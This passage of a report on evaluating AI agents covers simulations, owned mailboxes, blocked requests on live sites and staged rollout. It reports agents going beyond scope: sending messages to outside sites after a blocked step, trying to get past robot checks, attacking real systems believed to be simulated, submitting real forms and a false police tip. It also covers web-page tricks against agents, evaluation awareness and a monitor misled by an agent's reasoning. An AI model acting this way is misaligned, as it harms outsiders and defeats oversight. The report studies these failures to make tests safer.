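| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% |

On 68 of the 153 tasks, every model failed. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% of those on GPT-5.4. The models date from early 2026 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores also partly measure how well websites block bots. The researchers closely read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and found that the model hit an anti-bot barrier in eight and stopped just before submitting in seven.

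#### What the blocked request shows

The saved request lets the tester compare the agent's conclusions with what it tried to send. While ordering food on DoorDash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 concluded that both items in the cart were correct. But its last request lacked the cart's identifier, so that request couldn't have placed an order.

The block can also distort the test. In a run on the cosmetics site Soko Glam, the blocking rule matched an early request that the checkout page sent while most of the address was still empty. The recording ends while the agent is typing the street name. An interception normally ends the run, so the block may have stopped the agent before it could finish, though Zhang and colleagues present this as an agent that failed to commit to the purchase.

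When a request is blocked, even correctly, the real server never replies to it. An owned mailbox accepts the assistant's email, so the tester can see what the assistant does next and whether a second copy arrives.

#### What still gets through

Zhang and colleagues say their protection covers only each task's marked request, and they expressly don't guarantee that other browsing has no side effects. For example, agents may sign up for accounts using a disposable email address. In a task on the scheduling site Doodle, the successful agent created a real account before it reached the blocked request.

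The block also doesn't work if the agent moves to another website. When one agent couldn't apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, it turned the application into a contact message on viewit.ca. The blocking program was checking only for a request to Zillow, so if the agent sent the message, a real landlord may have received an enquiry from a person who doesn't exist.

The researchers looked for such leaks in 177,687 other requests of the kinds that can change data. Most were tracking, technical checks or page queries. They inspected by hand 464 requests containing words such as "submit" or "payment" and found none that completed an irreversible action. This is good evidence that no orders or payments went through, but weaker evidence about messages, since a request can send one without containing any of those words.

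The published scores add up to about 215 passed runs, but the program blocked a final request in only 111 of all 1,224 runs, so more than 100 runs must have passed without a block. Some of them presumably stopped at a phone check, as the rules allow, but the published totals don't show how many.

Another problem is that the 144 websites hadn't agreed to the test. The scoring rules also fail an agent that meets a robot check and doesn't try to solve it, and one agent repeatedly tried to get past Zillow's robot check. Zhang and colleagues tell other researchers to respect websites' policies and avoid heavy traffic, but it is hard to see how a test can reward attempts to pass robot checks and also respect the owners' wishes.

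A tester can avoid much of this by blocking requests only in accounts they control. For instance, the office assistant might write its email in the tester's own webmail account while a program blocks the request that clicking "Send" triggers.

### Public sites with local targets

Some designs let agents read live websites but send risky actions elsewhere. For *MemVenom*, a security study, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks on public shopping, airline and job-search sites. To test whether the agents would also take harmful actions the user hadn't asked for, the researchers built local pages where each of those actions could succeed without hurting anyone.

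| Harmful action | Local target | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Following a link to a deceptive page | A decoy page that collects no passwords | The browser reaches the page, or the server records the visit |
| Leaking private data | An invented profile containing a unique string, and a form | The string arrives at the server |
| Transferring money | A fake bank with demo credits | The server records the expected recipient and amount |
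| Deleting a file | A file manager with placeholder files | The server marks the right file as deleted |

These local pages are owned targets, and the unique string works like a test token. The tester gets clear evidence of a harmful action while the agent still works on varied, real pages.

The design protects outsiders only from the four actions that have a local target. An agent could still submit a form on a public site, so the tester has to restrict it to reading there. The targets are also easy to recognise, because their addresses point to the agent's own machine. An agent that notices this may behave differently than it would with an ordinary bank's address.

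The office assistant could use the same split. It might look up the client's registered name on a public website, while its only mail server and webhook receiver belong to the tester.

### The tester's own accounts on real services

Some benchmarks let agents change data on real services, but only in accounts set up for the test. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the official interfaces of GitHub and the note-taking service Notion for 51 of its 127 tasks. Each run starts from prepared pages or code, and a script then checks the result and restores the starting state. In Notion, MCPMark keeps the originals in a separate area from the copies that the agent may change.

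Toolathlon also combines its local programs with real services such as Google Sheets, Google Calendar and Notion. Its public testing service provides accounts that are already set up, so they are consented targets for anyone who uses it. Testers who host the benchmark themselves must register their own accounts and supply the credentials, according to EvalScope, an evaluation tool that supports Toolathlon.

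OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, needs a real Google account for some of them. OSWorld's *Google Account Guideline* tells each tester to register a blank, private account, because people sharing one would reset each other's data and spoil the results. It also tells testers to switch off two-step verification, which is acceptable only because the account holds no real messages.

These tests show whether an agent can handle the real service, including its current interface and error messages. They don't show that real services are harder for agents than local ones. In MCPMark, GPT-5 completed 76% of the local database tasks and 42% of the Notion tasks, but it did slightly better on GitHub (48%) than on local browser tasks (43%), and the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

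Most of the work is preparation. MCPMark's tasks took experts three to five hours each to create, and Toolathlon's took four to six hours each to program, plus about five hours for each round of checks. Running the tasks is quicker, with ten parallel processes getting through Toolathlon's 108 tasks in about 70 minutes.

Owning the account doesn't limit whom the agent can contact from it. The AI Village agents had their own Gmail accounts too. An issue copied into a public GitHub repository can also reach outsiders, because GitHub notifies real users mentioned in it. The tester should keep test repositories private, remove real names and restrict recipients as in any other live test.

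### Which method to choose

The ratings in the table are judgements, and they assume that the tester has closed the network to everything the method doesn't need.

| Method | Realism | Risk to outsiders | Repeatability | Cost | What the tester observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Low to medium, depending on the stand-in | Very low | High if replies are fixed | Low | The tool call and the response to an invented reply |
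| Copied sites and local services | Medium, or high if the real software runs locally | Very low | High | High to build, low to run | The agent's clicks and the changes in the copy |
| Provider's test mode | High for the request, low for its consequences | Low, but notifications may go out | High | Low | Whether the provider accepts the request |
| Blocked requests on live sites | High up to the last step | Medium, since other requests go through | Low, because sites change | High | The content of the last request |
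| Public sites with local targets | High for reading, lower for the risky action | Low if the agent only reads public pages | Medium | Medium | Whether the risky action reached its local target |
| Own accounts on real services | High | Low if the account can't reach others | Medium, with a reset after each run | Medium to high | The changes in the account |
| Owned mailboxes and webhook receivers | High for sending and delivery | Low with working barriers | Medium, because delays vary | Medium | What arrived, when and how often |

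A good rule is to simulate a wide range of situations, then use owned targets to confirm that the action works. Someone testing the office assistant might simulate several thousand invoice requests with missing attachments, similar client names and misleading old threads. These runs would show which situations lead the assistant to write to the wrong person or report something false.

The tester then repeats perhaps 200 of the simulated cases with real deliveries to the owned mailbox and webhook receiver. About half should be a random sample, which gives an unbiased comparison with the simulation. The rest should be cases where the assistant failed or hesitated, and cases that depend on the mail system, such as those involving attachments, blind copies and lost confirmations.

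If the simulated and real runs disagree, the tester should first suspect the simulation. The tester can record the real replies and use them to correct the simulated tool before the next round, as recordings from real accounts were used in ClawsBench. Once an agent passes the simulation, the tester should still go on to the live runs.

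## Do results on owned targets carry over to real use?

Results from owned targets carry over well for the mechanics of a task, such as whether an email had its attachment or was sent twice. They carry over less well when the outcome depends on how people reply, how messy the data is or whether the model treats the situation as real. The interval of 1.1% to 5.7% for the office assistant's misdirected emails accounts only for chance, so the rate in real work could fall outside it because conditions differ from the test.

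### What a test leaves out

A better test can narrow most of these differences, but only real use will reveal the rest.

| Difference from real work | What a better test can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replies as a client would | Send replies adapted from old correspondence, including impatient and confused ones | Replies that nobody thought of |
| The data is tidy | Copy the faults of real records, such as missing months and near-identical client names | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
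| Mail filters differ | Open test mailboxes at several large providers | The filter at each client's company |
| Outside systems differ | Run the client's accounting software locally | Outages and updates on the client's side |
| Every run starts afresh | Let some runs continue for weeks without a reset | Years of accumulated threads and contacts |
| The model may notice the test | Remove the clues, and compare runs with and without them | No proof that the model didn't notice |

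### Do built pages predict what happens on real ones?

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tested whether web pages could trick five browser agent programs into unsafe actions, for example with a pop-up that demands identity verification in the middle of a survey. On 500 tasks using simple pages they had built, the tricks worked 67.5% of the time. They then copied pages from 26 real websites to their own machines and added the most effective kinds of trick to make 104 more test pages. On these, the success rate was 12.4% lower.

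On the copied pages, the agents got lost, clicked the wrong element or crashed, but they were no more careful. One program, LiteWebAgent, frequently failed on text containing characters such as £, which an office assistant would encounter in British invoices. Among the runs that ended in either the unsafe action or a refusal, the tricks worked more than 70% of the time, about as often as on the built pages. An agent that learns to handle complicated pages could therefore become easier to trick on them.

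This is fairly good evidence that simple pages can reveal a real weakness. But unlike live sites, the copied pages never changed or blocked bots, and all the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The wording of one sentence on a page could matter more than how realistic the rest of the page is. When a course registration form asked the agent to complete extra steps for the course it was registering for, the trick worked 78% of the time on average, compared with 48% when the form named a different course. These figures seem to come from only about a dozen runs per agent and wording, so they are rough. Even so, someone testing the office assistant should probably spend more time on realistic threads and error messages than on making the test mailbox look like Gmail.

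### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. METR (2026) named this as its main disagreement with Anthropic in its March review of the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests.

A model that notices a test may behave better than it would in real use, which is the usual worry, or worse, because it concludes that its actions can't hurt anyone. A tester who discovers that the model noticed the test therefore doesn't know whether the error rate with real clients will be higher or lower.

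Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. The simplest method is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but these remarks may be incomplete or slanted. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the PyPI incident to ask Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers. It did so in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

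The researchers also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5's reasoning described its environment as simulated, the tool's description contained signs that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false details, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

A more informative method is to change the clues and see whether the behaviour changes. The tester could give the assistant the same tasks twice, once with addresses under a reserved name and once with an ordinary domain. This takes many runs if errors are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of misdirected emails from 2.5% to 5%, the tester needs about 900 independent runs with each kind of address.

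### Details that give a test away

An address at `example.com`, an inbox with no old messages and a client called "Test Company" all suggest a test. Models also check less obvious details. When Anthropic's internal research model tried to determine whether it had reached the real internet, it checked security certificates, reply times and whether a well-known public file store was in its usual place. It decided that one reply, after 0.155 seconds, was too fast for a real connection, although the connection was real. Even a realistic setting can therefore look fake to a model.

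An ordinary-looking domain that the tester owns gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested, because the domain has normal DNS entries, can have a genuine certificate and receives mail through the public mail system. Registration dates are public, so it helps to register the domain months before the test. The tester can fill the mailbox with invented correspondence from several writers, including typing errors and unanswered questions. The test token should look like one of the client's usual invoice numbers.

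Anthropic suspects that the models it tested could sometimes tell they were in a simulation because a language model had written the human messages, and those messages sounded like it. Testers can avoid this problem by adapting the replies of simulated people from real correspondence, with names and private details removed.

The tester can also use one of Anthropic's methods to look for clues that the tool results are artificial. The tester shows a separate copy of the model each tool result on its own and asks whether it came from a real system. If the copy repeatedly flags the same detail as artificial, the tester can fix that detail before the main runs.

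A model that does well on this check may still misread the same details during a task. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the tool results from the PyPI incident probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised a result as a sign that it was on the real internet in only about 1% of its steps.

### When a model takes the real world for a test

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents in its hacking tests as closer to operational failures. It said Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

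The company now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers cut off an incident's transcript at an important point, edited the evidence the model had just seen and let the model continue. Another AI model judged whether the first model still took the action. They repeated this many times for each edit to measure how often it did.

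| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real system, such as certificate details | Said far more often that the target might be real (88%, up from about 11%), but continued about as often as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by that route, but looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays |
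| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one | Never backed off within ten steps, compared with 5.5% of replays before |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Backed off every time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record showing a business several years old | Still acted against the real system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
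| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | Acted in 23%, almost always only reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | Stopped completely |

The replays differ from fresh runs because the model continues from a transcript that may already contain its own harmful actions, which may encourage more of them. Comparing the edits with one another is more reliable than reading any single percentage as the rate in normal use.

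The three models needed different information to stop. Mythos 5 continued despite strong hints that the system was real, and only an unambiguous statement stopped it. The internal research model responded only rarely to signs that the company was real. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part and rarely questioned this until the researchers asked who had given permission.

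The office assistant is most like Opus 4.7. It has good reason to think that a client's address in an old thread belongs to a real person, because most addresses in an office mailbox do. But the assistant can recognise this without knowing that the client is off limits, so a more realistic test can't replace a clear scope.

#### Why models assume a simulation

Models often have good reason to think their surroundings are artificial. Anthropic explained in July that most of its hacking benchmarks have no internet connection and that the model is told so. Many of its training tasks are also simulations, and the company thinks this may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

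Some of those training tasks resemble office work. In one, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket and had access only to a fictional colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card could be financial misuse, then used it anyway because it correctly believed it was in a sandbox. Anthropic found reckless, dishonest or destructive acts excused this way in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. That is rare, but a tester shouldn't want an assistant that handles money to base its actions on whether it thinks the money is real.

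#### How newer models behaved

Anthropic also built a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

This is a clear improvement, but the figures don't predict how often the models would harm a real outsider. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The two later models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. With a real company, they might have stopped, or they might have explained away the signs that it was real, as Mythos 5 did. A simulation can't show which they would do, because it involves no real outsiders.

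Newer models didn't behave better in every case. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the internal research model began attacking neighbouring machines, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, while Opus 5 almost never did.

#### Mistakes in ordinary tasks

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. That is probably true of break-ins, but models have made milder mistakes in tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around access limits. The company judges their impact minimal and much less serious than that of the hacking incidents.

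Three of the cases closely resemble the office assistant's. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. An agent being tested on an owned mailbox could similarly turn to a real one if the owned mailbox stops working.

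An instruction to stop before the final submission works only if the agent can tell which step is final. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had this instruction but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. But the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, and the department objected to the delay.

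On this evidence, a tester can't rely on the agent to recognise outsiders and leave them alone. The agent may overlook or explain away signs that a person is real, or it may recognise that they are real and assume they have agreed. The tester therefore still needs to block every recipient other than the owned targets.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The agent's reasoning can't mislead a rule that checks only the office assistant's addresses.

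### Do realistic tests need the internet?

Cutting off internet access protects outsiders but can make a test less informative. Irregular argues for allowing access in hacking tests because real attackers have it. A model tested without it might seem less dangerous than it is, and its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

AISI allowed internet access for much the same reason. It says this was common practice and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It still wants realistic tests, and is building finer network controls so that agents can have limited internet access.

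Anthropic has gone furthest in isolating its tests. In October it went beyond its August default for hacking tests and cut internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report, the cut-off will last only until the company has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work. Tests of web search are affected most, since a saved collection of pages can't show how well a model handles the live web.

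The positions are closer than they first appear, since AISI now requires a reason for each grant of access and Anthropic's August rules allow exceptions. The remaining dispute is over how much realism a test loses without a connection. Running the same tasks with and without a connection, under close supervision, would answer this better than the general argument about attackers.

Some of the realism can come from the target itself. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on real devices, databases, networks and hosted services that keep their normal defences, with no planted weaknesses. If the tester controls such a system, the agent can face realistic obstacles without being able to reach anyone else.

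Two further sources may help settle whether results on owned targets carry over to real use. Irregular has promised a white paper on standards for internet access, and METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The office assistant doesn't depend on the outcome. It needs only the tester's two receivers and saved copies of any web pages it has to read.

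### From owned targets to real clients

Even after an assistant passes on owned targets, its use should widen in stages, first to informed volunteers and then to a few real clients, with a person approving each message. This is safer than giving it access to every client at once. Before each stage, the tester should write down which results would send the assistant back to the previous stage.

Experience from real use can be useful evidence. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. But a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed one, and Anthropic didn't find the January break-in by an early version of the same model until August.

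#### Volunteers

Once the assistant's error rate on owned targets is acceptable, the tester can add the exact addresses of a few volunteers to the allowlist. If ten people each agree to receive at most five emails, the assistant can send no more than 50. That is too few to measure a rare error, but enough to find out whether people understand the summary, what they write back and whether their mail systems treat the emails as spam. The tester should ask the volunteers to check their spam folders, because otherwise the tester can't tell a filtered message from one that nobody answered.

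Testers can also use the volunteers' replies to build further tests. If a volunteer answers "Isn't this last month's?" and the assistant sends the summary again without checking, the tester can recreate the exchange in an owned mailbox and run it a hundred times without sending volunteers any more emails.

#### A limited release with human approval

In the next stage, the assistant prepares summaries that a few real clients are already due to receive, so the clients get no extra email. An employee checks each summary before it goes out. The business should still tell the clients that an AI system prepares the summaries and whom to contact about mistakes.

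The employee should see the full list of recipients, as in a dry run, and the opened attachment. They should check these against the invoice records rather than the assistant's description of what it has done.

The employee's corrections provide a new measurement of the agent's error rate. If the employee checks 300 messages and finds nothing to correct, the highest plausible error rate is about 1%, using the 3/*n* rule. This assumes the employee would have noticed every error, which becomes less likely after weeks of approving correct emails.

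To check the employee's attention, the tester can occasionally add a draft with a deliberate mistake. The tester can address it to an owned mailbox that looks like a client's, so that nobody outside receives it even if the employee approves it. The employee should know that such drafts will appear, but not when. Suppose the employee catches 18 of 20 planted errors and also corrects six of 300 genuine messages. If genuine errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones, the assistant probably made errors in about seven of the 300 messages (6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6.7), or 2.2%.

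The business can later drop the approval step for the simplest messages, such as monthly summaries to long-standing clients at unchanged addresses. The mail server should still block mail to anyone not on the client list. If the business changes the model, adds a tool or rewrites the prompt, it should test the assistant on the owned mailbox again before letting it write to clients.
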